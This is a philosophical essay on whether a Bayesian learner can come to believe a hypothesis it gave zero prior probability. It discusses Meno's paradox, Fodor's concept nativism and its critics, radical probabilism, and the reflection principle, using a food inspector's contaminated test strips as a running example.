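An agent can become confident of an exact hypothesis by conditionalizing on ordinary evidence only if it gave that hypothesis positive prior probability. If a coin's true bias lies in the support of the prior, the agent can narrow it down without ever settling on an exact value. Richer families of hypotheses require Schwartz's stronger condition, that for every positive amount, however small, the agent gives positive prior probability to the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below that amount.

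Good forecasts require less. If a hypothesis h has divergence D from the truth, the bound on log loss implies that the agent's expected extra loss over n observations is at most

n × D + ln(1/P(h)).

If the true bias is 0.7, D for a bias of 0.69 is about 0.00024 nats per toss. An agent that gives 0.69 a prior probability of one half therefore loses, on average, less than one extra nat over 1,000 tosses, even though its prior gives no probability to any bias between 0.69 and 1. The prior doesn't always need to include even a nearly correct hypothesis, because an average of poor hypotheses can sometimes predict better than any of them.

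None of these results involves language. Most coin biases between 0 and 1 have no finite description, but an agent with a uniform prior still learns to predict a coin with such a bias. The inspector could easily have described contaminated strips, but gave them no probability. Philosophers have nevertheless worried most about ideas that a learner cannot express, because it is hard to see how the learner could test them.

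### Meno's paradox

Plato raised an older form of the puzzle in the *Meno*, which he probably wrote in about 385 BCE (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Socrates and Meno want to find out what virtue is, and Socrates claims not to know. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he came across it (translation in Haslanger 2016, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*). Socrates turns the challenge into a dilemma: a man can't search either for what he knows, because he has no need to, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

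Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth, so what we call learning is recollection. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, thinks the key to Plato's solution is his distinction between knowledge and mere true belief. On that reading, someone with true beliefs about virtue can use them to search for it without yet knowing what it is.

A Bayesian agent with a prior is in a similar position between knowledge and ignorance. The inspector didn't know which kind of kitchen she was visiting, but she knew what results to expect from each, so she could look for the answer and recognize it. She wasn't looking for contaminated strips, but after her check failed, she could look for "whatever turned all five strips positive". This description fit the right explanation without stating it. It gave no probabilities for further tests, so she couldn't update on it, but it was enough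 to start a search.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about concepts. He was challenging a standard account of learning, in which people form and test hypotheses about what a word means. In a typical experiment, participants see objects of various shapes, colours and sizes and have to work out which ones count as a "dax", which might mean "anything small or red".

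Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out Fodor's argument. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a learner must consider a hypothesis that uses the concept. Anyone who can do that can already think with the concept, and so already has it. But nobody can learn a concept they already have. Fodor concluded that hypothesis testing can't teach anyone a concept, and he didn't count any other process as learning. A bump on the head, for example, might give someone a new concept, but they would not have learned it.

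Fodor made the argument more radical over time, as Rule and Piantadosi (2025) describe in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. In 1975 he argued that learning can't increase expressive power, the range of thoughts a mind can have. His reason was that a learner can already express any combination of existing concepts, and can't state the hypothesis needed to learn any other concept. In 1981 he added that almost no everyday concept has a definition in terms of simpler ones, so nearly all of them must be innate, including *carburetor*. By 2008 he held that people can't even learn a combination such as *green or triangular*.

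Rule and Piantadosi connect this to Bayesian learning. Data can change the probabilities of hypotheses but not the support, so Fodor counted such learning as "belief fixation", in which the learner only forms opinions using concepts it already has. Perfors and colleagues (2010) likewise describe a learner with a fixed mass of belief, which data shift from one hypothesis to another. A blog post in Fodor's defence, *Fodor on concepts* (2013), reduces his argument to the principle, presented as undeniable, that there is no induction without a hypothesis space.

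That principle is hard to reject, but it concerns what a learner can express. If Fodor was right, the inspector must have been able to think about contaminated strips before she learned of them. She was able to, but that doesn't mean she believed in them to any degree.

### Hypotheses a learner could generate

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, answers Fodor by distinguishing the latent hypothesis space, which contains every hypothesis the learner could represent, from the explicit space, which contains those it is considering. She compares the learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper. *The Tempest* is in the typewriter's latent space even if nobody has typed it, while a poem in Russian is not. But nobody can read, edit or burn a document until someone types it, and a learner likewise can test and compare only explicit hypotheses.

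On this account, the learner makes a hypothesis explicit by generating it from simpler parts, as a typist produces a document by pressing keys, and only then tests it. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". All our concepts are innate if that means only that our brains can represent them, but we may still have to learn to think with them.

She also argues that every theory of learning needs a latent space. Any explanation of how a learner adds a hypothesis from outside its latent space must describe a process, and everything that process could produce forms a larger latent space. For example, a machine that can swap its English keyboard for a Cyrillic one can produce Russian poems, but those poems were already in the latent space of the machine with changeable keyboards. Without such a process, hypotheses would have to appear at random, in a way that no rule could explain.

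The drawback of this argument is that "latent" covers almost anything. The inspector might think of contamination because a colleague mentions it, so her latent space has to include whatever any colleague could get her to understand. The psychologist Susan Carey made a similar complaint about the philosopher Georges Rey, who appears to count every concept a mind could come to express as one it already possesses. Rule and Piantadosi report that she called this usage "unproblematic, but empty".

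The distinction also leaves open where the probabilities come from. If the agent has a prior over its whole latent space, it is an ordinary Bayesian agent with a very long list of hypotheses, and it can't learn any hypothesis to which that prior gives zero probability. If only explicit hypotheses have probabilities, Bayes' theorem doesn't cover generating a new one, and the agent needs a separate rule for how much probability to give it.

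Deigan objects to a different step in Fodor's argument, the assumption that anyone who considers a hypothesis must already have been able to think it. Suppose Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 and gets number 58, though she was never able to draw that ball on purpose. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses at random could come to consider one that it was not already able to think.

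His example is Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum's model of how children learn about magnets. The child starts with the theory that magnets attract one another and other objects do nothing. A random change to this theory introduces a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which don't attract each other. The new theory fits the child's observations better, so the child keeps it and can then think about magnetic objects.

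One objection is that the child tests the new theory systematically, and so seems able to think it. Deigan compares the child to a terrible golfer whose lucky shot lands a foot from the hole. The golfer can make the putt from there, but this doesn't show that he was able to play the whole hole that well. Deigan concedes that some technical sense of "ability" might rescue Fodor's argument, but doubts that anyone will find one that matters for having a concept. Rule and Piantadosi point out that Deigan's reply doesn't apply to learners that search in a fixed order.

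Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't remove the limit on priors. The magnet model's grammar gives every theory it can generate a positive prior probability. The child's situation is therefore the reverse of the inspector's, since the true theory has a positive prior in the model but, on Deigan's account, the child can't yet think it. A theory that the grammar can't generate still has probability zero. Ullman and his co-authors concede that, in one sense, their learner only moves probability around a space that was there from the start. Deigan thinks they concede too much to Fodor, but they are right about the probabilities.

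### Bootstrapping and building from old parts

Carey replies to Fodor that children can bootstrap their way to new concepts. In Rule and Piantadosi's summary of her main example, a child first learns the counting words as a list of empty placeholders, like a rhyme. The child can also represent small sets of objects. By matching the first few words to small sets, the child notices that each step along the list goes with adding one object. The child then extends this pattern to the rest of the list, and so gains number concepts that go beyond anything innate.

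Rey replies that a child who can draw the analogy must already have had the resources to express the result. He grants that bootstrapping increases what the child can actually express, but denies that it increases what the child's mind could express in principle. The philosopher Jacob Beck observes that Carey doesn't specify which analogies the child can draw, which makes it hard to decide between her and Rey. If the possible analogies form a definite set, Perfors's argument applies to that set too. Bootstrapping may well describe how children learn to count, but it doesn't show that they learn anything outside their latent space.

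Rule and Piantadosi instead accept that people cannot gain expressive power. They argue that human minds, like general-purpose computers, can already express any computation in principle, and that every concept is a computation. New concepts are then combinations of old parts in a "language of thought", the mind's inner code. For example, a child that starts with *cause*, *go* and *up* can build "x lifts y" as "x causes y to go up". The parts don't have to be concepts, just as the bits that make up a letter on a computer are not letters. This would explain why nobody can define *carburetor* in terms of simpler everyday concepts.

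In practice, memory limits what a mind can express, and learning can loosen that limit. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, so a thought that needs six is out of reach. If it learns two useful groups of three symbols and names each one, it can express the thought with two symbols. Fodor knew that such shortcuts exist but considered them irrelevant, because a mind with unlimited memory wouldn't need them. Rule and Piantadosi answer that no human has unlimited memory, which is a good reply if the question is how people learn.

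Rule and Piantadosi also propose that having a concept is a matter of degree. On their view, the less outside information a mind needs to pick out a concept, the more fully it has that concept. They illustrate this with a word processor and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of it. If the program has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user has to supply only their order, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of the roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits, so the program already contains about 91% of the information. (They print 36,316 bits and 94%, but they used natural logarithms, which don't give bits.)

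A Bayesian learner needs less information to pick out a more probable hypothesis. A hypothesis with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten bits, and each doubling of its probability saves one bit. Rule and Piantadosi infer from this that Fodor's "belief fixation" is itself a way of acquiring concepts. Their inference seems to blur the difference between understanding a hypothesis and believing it. Lindley understood what it would mean for the moon to be made of green cheese, though he gave it a probability of one in a million. The number of bits is more convincing as a measure of how easily an idea comes to mind.

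### Is the prior a belief?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science follows standard usage in defining a prior as the degree of belief in a hypothesis before seeing any data. It is odd to say that somebody believes a hypothesis to degree 1/10,000 when it has never crossed her mind, but people do believe things they aren't thinking about. A minute ago, you presumably believed there was no giraffe in your kitchen, even if you had never considered the matter.

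We can explain such beliefs as dispositions. Romanovskiy describes how de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief by the bets they actually make. He also describes a weaker definition, which uses the bets they would be disposed to make and so covers people who think gambling is immoral. On this reading, the inspector had some belief in contamination all along if she would have refused to bet her house on the strips.

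But we can't offer her this bet without mentioning the strips, so if she hesitates, we can't tell whether she is acting on an old disposition or has just formed an opinion. The dispositional reading is plausible if she once heard of a contaminated box and thought no more of it. It is much less plausible for Solomonoff's mixture, which gives a probability to every program, because nobody has a betting disposition about the trillionth program on the list.

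If the brain generates hypotheses at random, a prior might instead be the chance that it generates a given hypothesis. That would be a real fact about the learner, but having a 1/10,000 chance of thinking of a hypothesis isn't the same as believing it to degree 1/10,000. An anxious person may often think of a plane crash while knowing that one is very improbable.

Many psychologists treat the Bayesian calculation as a tool for explaining behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) say that Bayesian models explain why people behave as they do by comparing their behaviour with the optimal solution to a problem. They don't claim that people calculate that solution, and they consider doing so impossible for complex tasks. The prior in such a model is part of the scientist's description and need not exist in the learner's head.

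This view avoids strange beliefs, but it makes the slogan nearly empty. Suppose the inspector ends up 38% sure of contamination after five positive tests. A modeller can work backwards to a prior of about one in 10,000. If she had ended up 5% sure, the prior would have been about one in 120,000. The modeller can find a prior to match any final probability between 0 and 1, so her conclusion alone isn't evidence that she believed in contamination beforehand. The prior explains something only if it predicts other behaviour, such as how soon she would suspect the strips in the next restaurant.

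### Changing one's mind without conditionalization

The slogan also assumes that learning must happen by conditionalization. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the laws of probability alone don't require this.

Jeffrey went further in a view he called radical probabilism. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey answered that it is "probabilities all the way down". An experience may change an agent's beliefs without making the agent certain of any proposition, and the agent may be unable to put what it learned into words. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence is one rational way to respond, but a radical probabilist can accept others. A change of belief could then raise a probability from zero without breaking any law of probability.

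Some constraint is still necessary, or an agent could believe whatever it liked from one day to the next. Brian Skyrms, a later defender of radical probabilism, used the principle of reflection. Under this principle, an agent's present probability for a hypothesis should equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it now considers each. For example, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be 80% or 20% sure tomorrow should be 50% sure today.

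Reflection restores a weak form of the slogan. Probabilities are never negative, so the average of an agent's possible future probabilities for a hypothesis can be zero only if the agent gives no chance to any positive value. An agent that gives the hypothesis a probability of zero must therefore be certain that it won't change its mind. An agent that gives it a probability of one in a million may still change its mind, but it can assign at most a one in 500,000 chance to finding the hypothesis at least 50% probable at any particular later time.

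The usual argument for reflection is that an agent that violates it can lose money by its own reckoning. Suppose an agent gives H no probability but thinks it may later give H a probability of one half. It will give away a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, because it considers the ticket worthless. If its probability for H then rises to one half, it will pay 50 cents to get the ticket back, and will have lost 50 cents whether or not H is true. If its probability stays at zero, it can at best break even.

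This argument doesn't work against someone who thinks of a new hypothesis. A bookmaker can't ask the inspector for a ticket on contaminated strips without giving her the idea. He could instead wait for five positive tests and sell her, for 99 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the kitchen is careless. If he then mentions contamination and she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, she becomes almost certain that the strips are contaminated, in which case her tests give no information about the kitchen. Her probability that the kitchen is careless, whatever the state of the strips, drops to about one half, and she sells the ticket back for 50 cents. She has lost 49 cents, but only because he had thought of something she had not, which makes her less well informed than him but not irrational.

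Demski and Garrabrant also hold that an agent smaller than its world must change its beliefs in ways that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework, and that this ruins many theoretical guarantees. The agent can still obey the laws of probability at each moment, and it can follow the reflection principle for changes it can foresee. For ideas it can't foresee, it needs a further rule, such as a limit on how much probability new hypotheses receive.

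### A grain of truth in the forecasts

Sterkenburg and de Heide's completed agent measure, which multiplies an agent's forecasts together, applies whatever rules the agent follows, provided there is a fixed account of what it would forecast after each run of data. Suppose that the agent's total log loss never exceeds that of the true hypothesis T by more than c nats, on any run of data. Its probability for every run is then at least

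e^(−c) × T's probability for that run.

The difference between the two is never negative, so we can treat it as the contribution of other hypotheses. The agent therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who gave T a prior of e^(−c) and divided the rest among those other hypotheses. If c is ln 2, that prior is one half. Any agent with a fixed limit on its extra loss has a grain of truth in this sense, even if it has never conditionalized.

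But this grain of truth need not be a belief, because the combined distribution includes forecasts that the agent would base on hypotheses it hasn't thought of yet. The grain may depend on what a colleague would suggest next year. An agent can also sometimes predict well without a grain of truth. The extra loss of Laplace's rule grows without limit, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of tosses, but its forecasts still approach the coin's true bias.

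The slogan is therefore true of an agent that learns only by conditionalizing on ordinary evidence and wants to become confident of an exact hypothesis. It is false of an agent that only wants to predict well, and misleading about people who think of new hypotheses. On the morning of her visit, the inspector may have had no opinion about whether her strips were contaminated. She could still learn that they were, because she noticed that her results were too improbable under both her hypotheses and could understand a third when it occurred to her.
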